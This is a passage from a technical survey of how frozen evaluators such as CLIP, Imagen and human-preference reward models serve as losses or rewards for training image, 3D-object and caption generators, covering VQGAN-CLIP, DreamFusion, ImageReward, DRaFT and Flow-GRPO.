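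Part of the gain may also come from the extra weight LILIE gives to the final stages of denoising. When an estimate is already very close to the clean image, LILIE makes the remaining errors about 4.9 times larger relative to pixel values. A pixel loss reweighted similarly might capture some of the same benefit.

LILIE did not beat the older evaluators when each was combined with the pixel loss. LPIPS was ahead after one pass through the data, at 48.65 to LILIE's 53.01, and the two were almost level after two passes. Training the encoder on captions also did not clearly make the generator better at following prompts. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions, adding LILIE to the pixel loss raised the score from 33.6% to 36.4%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points on each figure. Like every perceptual loss, LILIE compares the output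 with a target image and does not use the prompt.

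## CLIP similarity as a loss for matching images to text

A perceptual loss needs a target image, but a user who types "a watercolour of a lighthouse" doesn't have one, and thousands of different pictures would satisfy the request. CLIP can still provide a loss because the embedding of the sentence can replace the embedding of a target image.

But the sentence is a much weaker target. An output that copies a target image exactly has a perceptual loss of zero, so training has at least one correct place to end. No image comes close to a cosine of 1 with a sentence, and good matches score around 0.3. If the optimiser finds an image that scores 0.45, the loss treats it as better than a real photograph of the scene, whatever it looks like. A pixel loss, which rescued the feature losses that failed on their own, can't help here because there are no target pixels. Success means a higher score and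 nothing else. (The same score can also train captioning models, in which case the image stays fixed and the text changes.)

### From a sentence to an image in VQGAN-CLIP

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe a method that had been in public use since April 2021. It joins two frozen networks, CLIP and an image generator called VQGAN, whose decoder turns a grid of latent numbers z into a picture. For each prompt, the program repeats five steps, 400 times in their experiments:

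1. Decode z into an image. The first z comes from random pixels or, for editing, from the picture that the user wants to change.
2. Cut many random crops from the image and alter each one with flips, tilts, changes of perspective, colour shifts and noise.
3. Compute CLIP's embedding of each altered crop.
4. Compare each embedding with that of the prompt and average the losses.
5. Pass the gradient back through CLIP, the crops and the decoder, and adjust z.

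The method changes only the latent code z, so it needs no additional training, but each prompt requires a new search, which took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Crowson and colleagues compared it with a small public version of GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion model, which took about 19,200 processor-hours to train but generates an image in ten seconds. They estimate that GLIDE takes less total computing time only after about 384,000 images.

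The gradient from a single image is noisy, and averaging over many altered crops reduces the noise. Tilting and shifting the crops also reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changing the perspective made the geometry more consistent, and adding noise helped separate the subject from the background. A small penalty on the squared values of z removed patches of unwanted texture.

### Cosine and squared angle

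Step 4 needs a formula. With a for the image embedding and b for the text embedding, the two usual choices are

L_cos = 1 − cos(a, b)

L_angle = arccos²( cos(a, b) )

VQGAN-CLIP uses the squared angle between the image and text embeddings, in radians, as its loss. If their cosine similarity is 0.30, the angle is 1.27 radians, or about 73 degrees, and the loss is 1.60. The cosine loss, which is one minus the similarity, would be 0.70.

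Both losses fall as the cosine rises, so for a single crop their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. The slope of the cosine loss is always 1, while that of the squared angle shrinks from 3.14 at a cosine of 0 to 2.53 at 0.4. When the program averages over many crops, the squared angle gives slightly more weight to those that match the prompt badly. This difference is minor over the range of cosines that CLIP produces, and misleading embeddings cause errors in both losses.

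### FuseDream: a higher score for the same picture

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading CLIP embeddings can be. They changed each pixel value of a natural image slightly in the direction that raised the CLIP score for a chosen text. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

Small changes to an image's pixel values can add up to a large change in CLIP similarity because there are so many values. An image at CLIP's usual input size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. If taking any one value from black to full brightness moved the cosine by only 0.0002, shifting every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, would raise the cosine by about 0.12 if every shift were in the direction that increases it. That is more than a third of the score of a good match.

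A frozen generator limits the images an optimiser can produce, but the CLIP score can still rise without the image matching the text. Liu and colleagues showed this with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They started from a latent code that produced a dog and adjusted it to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a realistic dog with slightly different colours.

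Their remedy, AugCLIP, replaces the score of the image I with the average score of randomly altered copies I′:

s_Aug(text, I) = E[ s_CLIP(text, I′) ]

The alterations change the image's colour, position and size, and blank out patches. A pattern of tiny changes that works on one exact image tends to fail once the image moves or changes colour, so it adds little to the average, whereas a real cat is still a cat in nearly all the copies. From the same starting point, AugCLIP turned the dog into a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as before. VQGAN-CLIP also averages over altered copies, although Crowson and colleagues present this mainly as a way to reduce noise.

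For a larger test, Liu and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions from the COCO dataset. A network then had to pick the right caption for each image from a list of 100. They ran the test with CLIP and with an older retrieval network that earlier text-to-image systems had used in training.

| Images | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, older network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
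| BigSleep (searches BigGAN's latent codes with CLIP) | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DM-GAN (trained with the older network) | 65.5% | 91.9% |

BigSleep scored higher than real photographs on CLIP, the network that guided its images, and DM-GAN did the same on the older network used to train it. Each scored lower than photographs on the other network. FuseDream scored close to photographs on the older network, but this is not solely due to AugCLIP, because FuseDream also has a better search method than BigSleep. It draws 10,000 random latent codes, keeps the few with the highest scores, and adjusts both the codes and the proportions in which it mixes them. Even with AugCLIP, FuseDream still scored higher than photographs on CLIP. Averaging the score over altered copies of an image reduces the effect of patterns that depend on exact pixels, but a feature that survives cropping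 and recolouring can still inflate the score.

### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

VQGAN-CLIP and FuseDream search for a latent code. CLIP guidance leaves the starting noise alone and changes the sampling path, the series of half-finished images through which a diffusion model reaches its result. At each step the model predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Nichol and colleagues shifted this mean in the direction that raises the CLIP similarity:

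μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇( f(xₜ) · g(c) )

Here f(xₜ) is the embedding of the noisy image, g(c) is the embedding of the prompt, Σ is the variance of the step, and s is a number that sets the strength.

The noise-aware CLIP also received the noise level as an input. Others had guided diffusion models with ordinary CLIP, but they usually needed augmentations and additional losses to get recognisable results. In a side-by-side comparison, the noise-aware CLIP produced images of equal or higher quality without these additions.

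Training CLIP on noisy images did not make its score reliable, however. As Nichol and colleagues increased the guidance strength, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance did. They computed this score with the ordinary public CLIP, not the noise-aware one used for guidance. They suspected that the images had become adversarial examples, inputs that raise a network's score without having the quality the score is supposed to measure.

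To check, they showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more photorealistic and, separately, which matched the caption better. They set each method to the strength that people had preferred in earlier rounds, collected 1,000 comparisons for each question, and counted ties as half a win. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Elo rating for | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
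|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

An Elo gap of d corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free guidance would therefore beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% on caption match, which the CLIP score is supposed to measure. Against no guidance, CLIP guidance would win 69% of the time on caption match but only 52% on photorealism. CLIP's gradient did carry information about the prompt, but the CLIP score overstated how much CLIP guidance helped. The ratings don't show whether hidden pixel patterns or visible features caused the overstatement.

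Crowson and colleagues found the opposite order. Their raters, scoring from 1 to 5, gave GLIDE an average of 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance, while VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. But they could test only the small public GLIDE, which OpenAI had trained on filtered data. They also chose the twelve prompts themselves and told raters to prioritize matching the prompt over image quality. CLIP may have helped more in this test because the small generator had learned less. With only twelve prompts, the result is also much less certain than that of Nichol and colleagues.

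### StyleGAN-NADA and the directional loss

When CLIP's gradient changes the generator's weights, a fixed generator no longer keeps the images natural. In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) wanted to change what a generator produces, for example from dogs to cats, without using any pictures of the new subject. They first minimised the cosine distance between each generated image and the text "Cat", which they call the global loss, but this failed in every domain they tested.

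Training the generator with this loss caused two separate problems. The generator learned to add small pixel patterns that raised the score, much as in the attack on CLIP in *FuseDream*. The loss also did not reward variety. If one image has the highest cosine similarity with "Cat", the generator can minimize the loss by outputting that image every time.

The directional loss compares changes instead of positions. Gal and colleagues made two copies of the generator, froze one and trained the other. For every latent code w, the frozen copy shows what the image looked like before training. With E_I and E_T for CLIP's image and text networks:

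ΔT = E_T("Cat") − E_T("Dog")

ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))

L_direction = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

Each image should move in CLIP's space in the direction from "Dog" to "Cat", written ΔT. A two-dimensional example shows why this discourages collapse. ΔT points east, and two dog images start at (0, 0) and (0, 2). If training moves both one unit east, to (1, 0) and (1, 2), both losses are zero and the images remain different. If both end at (1, 1), one has moved north-east and the other south-east. Each movement has a cosine of 0.71 with ΔT, so each loss is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

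The loss is also harder to cheat, because a pixel pattern would have to produce the right change for every latent code. It ignores the length of the movement, so moving a tenth of a unit in the right direction gives the same zero loss as moving a whole unit. This may be one reason the dog generator produced cats, dogs and animals in between after training. Gal and colleagues dealt with this mixture by training another small network to choose latent codes from the cat-like region.

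StyleGAN has a mapping network, which converts random numbers into a latent code, and a synthesis network, which turns the code into an image. Training with the directional loss changes only the synthesis network, which has 24 million weights according to *HyperDomainNet* (2022), a later paper on the same task. For large changes of shape, Gal and colleagues restricted training further. Before each update, they froze the generator, briefly adjusted some latent codes with the global loss, and then trained only the layers whose codes had changed most. The global loss was good enough for this step because the search tends to stay among realistic images when the generator is frozen.

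Training usually took a few minutes. In a survey with 1,200 responses, people judged the resulting cats better than those from most methods trained on five or ten real cat pictures. The method worked best for style and fine detail and less well for large changes in geometry. It is also limited by what CLIP has learned and by how clear the prompt is. For instance, "Raphael painting" could mean the painter's style, a portrait of him or a picture of the cartoon turtle with the same name.

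### StyleGAN-T and the weight of the CLIP term

*StyleGAN-T* (Sauer, Karras and colleagues, 2023) made CLIP one part of a much larger training procedure. Its generator learned from 250 million captioned images, mainly through a discriminator that compared generated images with real ones. The paper added the squared-angle loss with a weight of 0.2. In a small-scale test, this lowered FID from 26.8 to 20.5 and raised the CLIP score from 9.8 to 11.7 on the paper's scale. The score was computed with a different CLIP model from the one used in the loss, which reduces the risk of an inflated result.

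This is essentially the global loss that had failed in StyleGAN-NADA. The discriminator probably explains the different result, since it can penalise both strange pixel patterns and a lack of variety. Sauer and colleagues report that, even with the discriminator, too much weight on CLIP reduced variety, worsened FID and eventually produced visible artefacts, so they kept the weight low.

After three weeks of training, Sauer and colleagues froze the generator and spent two days training its text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. They raised the CLIP weight to 50, which was 250 times higher, and saw no artefacts. The images matched their prompts better as measured by CLIP, and FID did not get worse, but they report no human ratings. They think the frozen generator suppresses artefacts because the text encoder can only select among images the generator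 can already make. The dog that stayed a dog in *FuseDream* is a reason for some caution, because it shows that a frozen generator can keep an image clean while the score rises for the wrong reason. StyleGAN-T also struggled to attach attributes to the right objects and to write legible text, and CLIP could do little to correct these problems because it handles word order and written text poorly.

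The five systems differ in what CLIP's gradient changes, and therefore in how much work each new prompt requires:

| System | What the gradient changes | Work for a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | Latent code | A new search of 400 steps |
| FuseDream | Latent codes and their mixing proportions | A new search, about three minutes |
| GLIDE with CLIP guidance | Sampling path | CLIP runs at every denoising step |
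| StyleGAN-NADA | Weights of the synthesis network | New training for each new kind of image |
| StyleGAN-T | Weights of the generator, then of the text encoder | None, and CLIP's image network is no longer needed |

### Dream Fields: scoring an object from every side

Captioned 3D models are scarce compared with captioned photographs, so Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues used CLIP as a loss to create 3D objects from text without any 3D training data (*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, 2021).

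They represent an object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF. This is a small network that takes a position in space and returns the colour and density of the material there. To render a picture, the program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours it meets. Every step is differentiable. With I(θ, p) for the picture from camera position p, and embeddings of length 1, the loss is

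L = − g( I(θ, p) ) · h(caption)

where g and h are CLIP's image and text networks. At each step, the program picks a random camera position around the object, renders a picture, scores it and adjusts θ. This does change the weights of a network, about 280,000 of them, but the network describes a single object, and each new caption needs a new one.

The CLIP loss alone produced severe artefacts. Half-transparent material floated in front of the camera or filled the whole view, and the shapes were unrealistic even where the textures suited the caption. Jain and colleagues therefore added a reward for leaving most of the space empty, put random backgrounds behind the object, and confined it to a box. Varying the camera position also mattered, because a narrow range of angles produced flat, billboard-like objects.

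Even with these additions, the results depended heavily on which network evaluated the objects. When objects were trained with one CLIP model, that same model matched them to the right caption 93.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for real photographs. A different CLIP model was right for 59.8% of the objects, and a similar network trained on other data was right for 35.6%. Both scored above 75% on photographs.

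### DreamFusion and score distillation

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the radiance field but replaced CLIP with Imagen, a frozen text-to-image diffusion model. Imagen does not return a score for an image, but their method, score distillation sampling, turns its noise prediction into a correction:

1. Render a picture x of the object from a random camera position.
2. Choose a noise level t and add known noise ε to the picture, giving zₜ.
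3. Let the diffusion model predict the noise in zₜ, given the prompt y. Call the prediction ε̂.
4. Use the difference between predicted and actual noise to change the object.

∇L = E[ w(t) · ( ε̂(zₜ; y, t) − ε ) · ∂x/∂θ ]

The factor w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. For example, ignoring the scaling factors, adding noise of 0.1 to a pixel with a brightness of 0.4 gives 0.5. If the model estimates the noise-free brightness as 0.7 for this prompt, its noise prediction is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Subtracting the added noise gives −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. Training moves against the gradient, so the pixel becomes brighter, towards 0.7. The last factor, ∂x/∂θ, converts this change in the pixel into a change to the object.

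The formula omits the derivative of the diffusion model, which the chain rule would require. Poole and colleagues found that the complete gradient did not produce realistic images, and that the missing term took a lot of computation and was unreliable at low noise. Without it, the program only runs the diffusion model forwards. They also show that the shortened formula is the exact gradient of a different objective, a weighted KL divergence between noisy versions of the rendered picture and the noisy images that the model expects. They suggest that different random starts may have produced nearly the same object because this divergence does not penalise lost variety. The objects also tended to have excessive colour and too little detail.

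For comparison, DreamFusion rebuilt Dream Fields with its own improved radiance field. A CLIP model that had played no part in training picked the right caption for 78.6% of the CLIP-trained objects and 75.1% of DreamFusion's. When the objects were rendered without colour, as shaded shapes only, the figure fell to 1.3% for the CLIP-trained objects, close to guessing, and to 42.5% for DreamFusion's. The CLIP loss had produced convincing surface colours on objects with almost no meaningful shape. DreamFusion avoided much of this by lighting the object from varying directions and sometimes rendering it without colour during training, so the evaluator wasn't the only reason for its better shapes.

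### The repeated-face fault

A simpler version of DreamFusion generated a bulldog with several faces, even though that version had the highest caption score on renderings that show only surface colours, without lighting. This common fault is called the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces.

The extra-face problem arises partly because the evaluator processes one picture at a time. When the camera is behind a dog, the picture shows the back of its head, but the diffusion model usually associates "a dog" with a face, so the correction adds one. From the front, the dog already has a face and needs no change. Each picture is plausible by itself, and no term in the loss compares them. *DreamCraft3D* (2023) makes this point about score distillation in general. Jain and colleagues had already warned of repeated patterns on several sides of an object when CLIP scored every view against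 the same caption.

Most researchers mainly blame the diffusion model's bias toward front views. *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) identifies bias in the model as the main cause, while the survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) says the likely one is a surplus of front views in the training images. DreamFusion adds "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt according to the camera's position. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model doesn't always produce the requested view. In an example from *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023), a diffusion model prompted for a back view of a peacock drew it from the front.

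Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, looked for viewpoint bias in both the training data and the diffusion model's predictions. In 10,000 images sampled from LAION-2B, a source of Stable Diffusion's training data, they found far more front views than side or back views. Front views were also too common among the clean images that the model predicted during score distillation. They used a CLIP-based classifier to assign viewpoints in both checks, and they describe the first check as preliminary. The evidence is consistent with the usual explanation but doesn't rule out others. Training the same diffusion model on data with balanced viewpoints would be a decisive test.

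The most direct remedy is to use a different evaluator. MVDream, a diffusion model fine-tuned to generate several views of an object together, reduced the fault in examples from *Dream-in-Style* (2024). It addresses both suspected causes at once, because it learns from more varied viewpoints and compares the views. According to *RecDreamer* (2025), such models can still fail on complex descriptions. Zhang and colleagues add that the fine-tuning weakens textures and makes unfamiliar kinds of object harder to generate.

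### Where these methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Score distillation was still an active research topic in 2025. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* builds on it, and *ConsDreamer* tries to remove the preference for certain views without further training or 3D data. One main alternative is to train a network to produce 3D objects directly, which requires scarce 3D data. The other is to generate a few views with a fine-tuned diffusion model and reconstruct the object from them. This is fast, but Zhang and colleagues say it suffers from similar inconsistencies.

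Their own method keeps the diffusion model frozen. It generates 20 pictures of the object from behind, extracts their layout from the model's internal features, and steers the corrections towards that layout. They checked the finished objects by hand for repeated faces and computed a CLIP view score, which compares pictures from four sides with the words "front view", "side view" and "back view".

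| System | Repeated faces | With the fix | CLIP view score | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidDreamer | 58.1% | 48.4% | 30.16 | 30.95 |
| Magic3D | 68.2% | 56.4% | 32.17 | 32.85 |
| DreamFusion | 72.7% | 63.6% | 32.85 | 33.29 |

All three systems use score distillation, and about half or more of their objects still had the fault after the fix. Zhang and colleagues used 124 prompts, but the percentages for Magic3D and DreamFusion don't correspond to whole numbers out of 124, so those rows probably cover fewer objects. At these sample sizes, each drop of about ten points has a standard error of roughly six points. No single drop is convincing, but the fault became less common in all three systems.

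This method uses CLIP to select the three best back views from the 20, discard corrections that don't fit the requested view, and compute the view score. CLIP no longer supplies the main loss. *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024) had warned that CLIP gives only coarse information about viewpoint, and the table supports this. The view score improves within each system as the fault becomes rarer, but it ranks the three systems in exactly the wrong order, with DreamFusion first and LucidDreamer last.

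## Fine-tuning generators and captioners on frozen reward scores

A captioning model writes a sentence about an image one word at a time. CLIP can score the finished sentence, but ordinary backpropagation can't carry the score's gradient to the captioner, because each word is a discrete choice from a fixed list. Captioners therefore learn from the score alone, which makes captioning the simplest case of policy-gradient training.

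### A CLIP reward for captions

Most captioners learn to imitate human-written captions, which often mention only the most prominent objects in a picture. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used CLIP to encourage more detail. The captioner trained for 15 passes over COCO's human captions, then for another 25 with a reward, the same rescaled cosine similarity that Hessel and colleagues had proposed for evaluating captions.

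For each image I, the program writes two captions. It gets the first, c_greedy, by always taking the most probable next word. It gets the second, c_beam, by keeping several partial captions open and choosing the most probable one at the end. The update is

∇J ≈ [ R(I, c_beam) − R(I, c_greedy) ] · ∇ log P_θ(c_beam | I)

Suppose c_greedy scores 0.75. If c_beam scores 0.80, the bracket is +0.05 and the update makes c_beam more likely. If c_beam scores 0.70, the bracket is −0.05 and the update makes it less likely. The c_greedy score is a baseline. Without it, the reward would be positive in both cases, so both updates would make c_beam more likely. Better captions would be favored only because their updates were slightly larger. Subtracting the baseline removes most of the noise this adds to the updates.

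The table compares four ways of training the same captioner. CIDEr measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions. In the retrieval test, a CLIP model receives a caption and has to find the image it describes.

| Trained on | CLIP score | Right image ranked first | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 0.758 | 21.8% | 110.3 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 20.9% | 124.9 |
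| CLIP reward | 0.860 | 42.5% | 11.2 |
| CLIP and grammar rewards | 0.793 | 35.8% | 71.0 |

Captions trained with the CLIP reward identified their images better than human captions did (29.5%), though the retrieval test also uses CLIP and so probably favours them. They also contained more detail than captions trained with the CIDEr reward. On a separate set of images, they included 20.8% of the background words that people had listed, compared with 13.1% for the CIDEr captions.

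But many of the captions were badly ungrammatical. One caption for a photograph of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP's training didn't require it to model language, and grammar rarely helps to tell one image's caption from another's, so CLIP was poor at detecting repeated and misplaced words.

To fix this, the researchers added a second score for grammar. They made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human-written ones. They then fine-tuned CLIP's text network, together with a small added network, to estimate the probability g(c) that a caption c is grammatical. The new reward was 2R + g(c). With this reward, the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", and the share of background words rose slightly, to 21.8%.

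Human raters preferred these captions to those from the captioner trained with the CIDEr reward by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. They also preferred them to captions from a model trained only on human captions, by 49% to 42%, but that difference could be chance with 500 judgements on 50 images. The grammar score covers only the kinds of damage in its training examples. A fluent caption that describes the wrong thing would still get a high g(c).

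### Reward models fitted to human choices

CLIP has a similar problem with generated images. Its score measures how well an image fits a text, so an image of a hand with seven fingers may still score well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageReward* that CLIP agreed with people about which of two images was better only 54.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Researchers therefore began to fine-tune CLIP and similar networks on human choices. People find it easier to compare two images than to give each a consistent mark, so most of the data consists of pairs. The reward model gives each image a score s, and training treats the difference as a prediction:

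P(people prefer x₁ to x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The loss is the negative log of the predicted probability for the image that people chose. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability for the first image is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if people chose that image and 1.31 if they chose the other. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

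For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts that users had written for an image generator. Trained annotators rated four to nine images per prompt for match to the text, realism and harmlessness, then ranked them. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs of images from 8,878 prompts. The reward model is built on BLIP, a network that processes the image and the text together, with a small network on top that outputs one number. The model overfitted quickly, and freezing some of BLIP's layers improved it.

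ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1% of the test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). Its average scores ranked six generators in the same order as human raters did, whereas FID's ranking was almost unrelated to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.09).

Averages over many images hide errors that matter in training, because a generator learns from the scores of individual images, where the reward model's judgments differ from people's about a third of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over many updates, but a consistent bias toward, say, saturated colours does not.

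Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from people who were making images for themselves. Their web app showed two images for the user's prompt, and the user picked one or declared a tie. PickScore, the resulting reward model, is a large version of CLIP fine-tuned on 583,747 such comparisons from 4,375 users. Its score is the product of the two embeddings, multiplied by a learned constant T:

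s = T · E_text(prompt) · E_image(x)

Training follows the same principle as ImageReward's, except that a tie counts as a preference of one half for each image. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The next table shows how often several evaluators matched users' choices on 500 test examples from the app. The simplest, an aesthetic predictor, applies a linear formula to CLIP's image embedding and ignores the prompt. Guessing scores above 50% because an example earns half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer is a tie.

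| Evaluator | Human data behind it | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 56.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10 | 56.8% |
| CLIP-H, the starting point for PickScore | None beyond web captions | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons, including its test set | 61.1% |
| HPS, first version | Choices between generated images | 66.7% |
| Other people | – | 68.0% |
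| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons | 70.5% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman. The people it beat were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who saw the prompt but didn't know what its writer had in mind. Its lead of 2.5 points is close to the margin of error for 500 examples. PickScore also had the advantage of learning from the same app's users, while ImageReward, trained on different people's choices, hardly beat ordinary CLIP. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a more attractive image over one that followed the prompt more closely.

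HPS (Human Preference Score) is another fine-tuned CLIP. Its second version was trained on 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images, according to *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). *HPSv3* (2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model. To allow for uncertain labels, it predicts a distribution of possible scores for each image instead of a single value. When two distributions overlap heavily, the model treats the preference as uncertain, so one careless annotation affects it less.

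### Asking a vision-language model

CLIP embeds the image and the prompt separately, so the embeddings can easily lose information about who is doing what to whom. A vision-language model can process the image together with a specific question about it.

In an early example, Black and colleagues based a reward on LLaVA's descriptions of generated images. The reward is calculated by matching each word of the prompt to the most similar word in the description and averaging the similarities. The reward for "a dolphin riding a bike" is therefore lower if the description leaves out the bicycle. The original generator never succeeded with that prompt, so training on it alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce. Training on prompts with many animals and activities made success possible.

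Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or LLaVA may find simple drawings easier to recognise. Only the second would be a bias in the evaluator, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

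VQAScore, introduced in 2024, replaces the description with a yes-or-no question:

s = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show [prompt]?" )

The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A doubtful match can receive 0.6 and a clear one 0.95. Unlike LLaVA's written description, this probability also has a gradient.

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned on human judgements of generated pictures and of answers to questions about pictures. It can compare two outputs or write a rating for one. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to check generators they had trained on other scores, and described it as the leading model at the time on a ranking of human-preference evaluators.

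### Passing the gradient through the reward model

A reward model built on CLIP or BLIP is differentiable, so a generator can learn from its gradient. Three methods from 2023, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, share this procedure:

1. Draw a prompt and some noise, and run the first denoising steps without keeping the information needed for a backward pass.
2. Run the last K steps and keep that information.
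3. Decode the result into an image and score it with the frozen reward model.
4. Pass the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the K steps, then update the generator.

The choice of K matters because of how the chain rule works over many steps. With T steps in total, the complete gradient is

∂s/∂θ = Σ from t = 1 to T of (∂s/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of θ on step t. Truncation keeps the terms from t = 1 to K and drops the rest. The middle factor is itself a product, with one factor for each later step. If each were 1.2, the product would be about 5 for the tenth step from the end, but about 7,600 for the first of 50 steps. The early steps would then drown out everything else. This is the explosion that Clark and colleagues observed in DRaFT.

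*Reward Score Matching* (2026) explains that the complete gradient is unbiased, while the truncated version drops the terms that capture how early steps affect the reward. Training with the truncated gradient still changes the early steps, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues trained a model using the gradient through only the final step, then used the trained weights for only part of the denoising process. The images showed that training had changed the early steps too, and that those changes mattered.

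The three methods choose K differently:

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|
| ReFL | One, chosen at random from the last 10 of 40, with a direct jump to the estimated final image |
| DRaFT | All 50 |
| DRaFT-K | The last K |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise |
| AlignProp | A random number between 0 and 50 |

ReFL trains the generator on ImageReward scores from after step 30 of 40, when they usually predict which images will turn out well. Xu and colleagues found this by scoring the generator's estimate of the final image at each step. For the first 15 steps, every estimate scored badly. ReFL also mixes in the generator's original training loss to slow overfitting.

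DRaFT-LV reduces the randomness of a one-step gradient by adding a little noise to the finished image, removing it with the model and scoring the result again. Two such repeats made training about twice as efficient. They added only roughly 10% more computation because generating the original image takes most of the time.

For AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps. Within two passes through the training prompts, the generator produced the same image for every prompt. Randomly varying K, the number of steps the gradient flows through, prevented this collapse.

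Results differ on which K is best. Xu and colleagues report that training through the final step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, while Clark and colleagues found it slightly better than ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an average reward of 3.30 with random K, 3.14 with K = 10 and 2.91 with K = 1. Clark and colleagues got the highest reward with a small K, but they compared fixed values, trained for longer and used different settings, any of which could explain the difference. These rewards don't show which K gives the best pictures, because a higher reward may come from exploiting the reward model.

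Memory was the main practical obstacle. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that a plain backward pass through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about 1,000 gigabytes, even for one image at a time. Training 800,000 added weights instead of the original 800 million halved the requirement. Recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass, as DRaFT does, reduced it further to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor.

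### Learning from groups of scores

DDPO needs only the score, but its basic update requires new images after every change to the weights. Black and colleagues therefore also used a version that can learn several times from the same batch. It multiplies each step's contribution by a ratio:

r = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here p_old is the probability under the weights that generated the images. If a step has become 1.1 times as likely since then, r = 1.1. The correction becomes unreliable when r moves far from 1, so the method limits the size of each update.

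Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, combine this ratio with a different way of rescaling the scores, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Researchers had already used GRPO to train language models on mathematics. One round works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate a group of images. Flow-GRPO uses 24.
2. Score every image with the frozen evaluator.
3. Within each group, subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage, A.
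4. For every denoising step behind an image, compute r and change the weights to increase min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A ).

The clip function keeps r between the two limits. With δ = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the update stops favouring a step once that step is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Step 3 matters because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose four images for "four giraffes" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.173, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. The update strongly favours the one partial success. If four images for "a red apple" score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. If the program had rescaled all eight scores together, their mean would have been 0.5, so the best giraffe picture and the worst apple would both have had an advantage of zero.

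The rescaling can also give a difference caused only by a quirk of the evaluator as much influence as a real improvement. If the giraffe scores had been 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.504, the advantages would have been the same as before.

Flow-matching models raised another difficulty. Their usual sampler has no randomness after the starting noise, so each step has only one possible outcome, and the training procedure has no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues changed the sampler to

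x_next = xₜ + [ v + (σₜ² / 2t) · n̂ ] · Δt + σₜ · √|Δt| · ε

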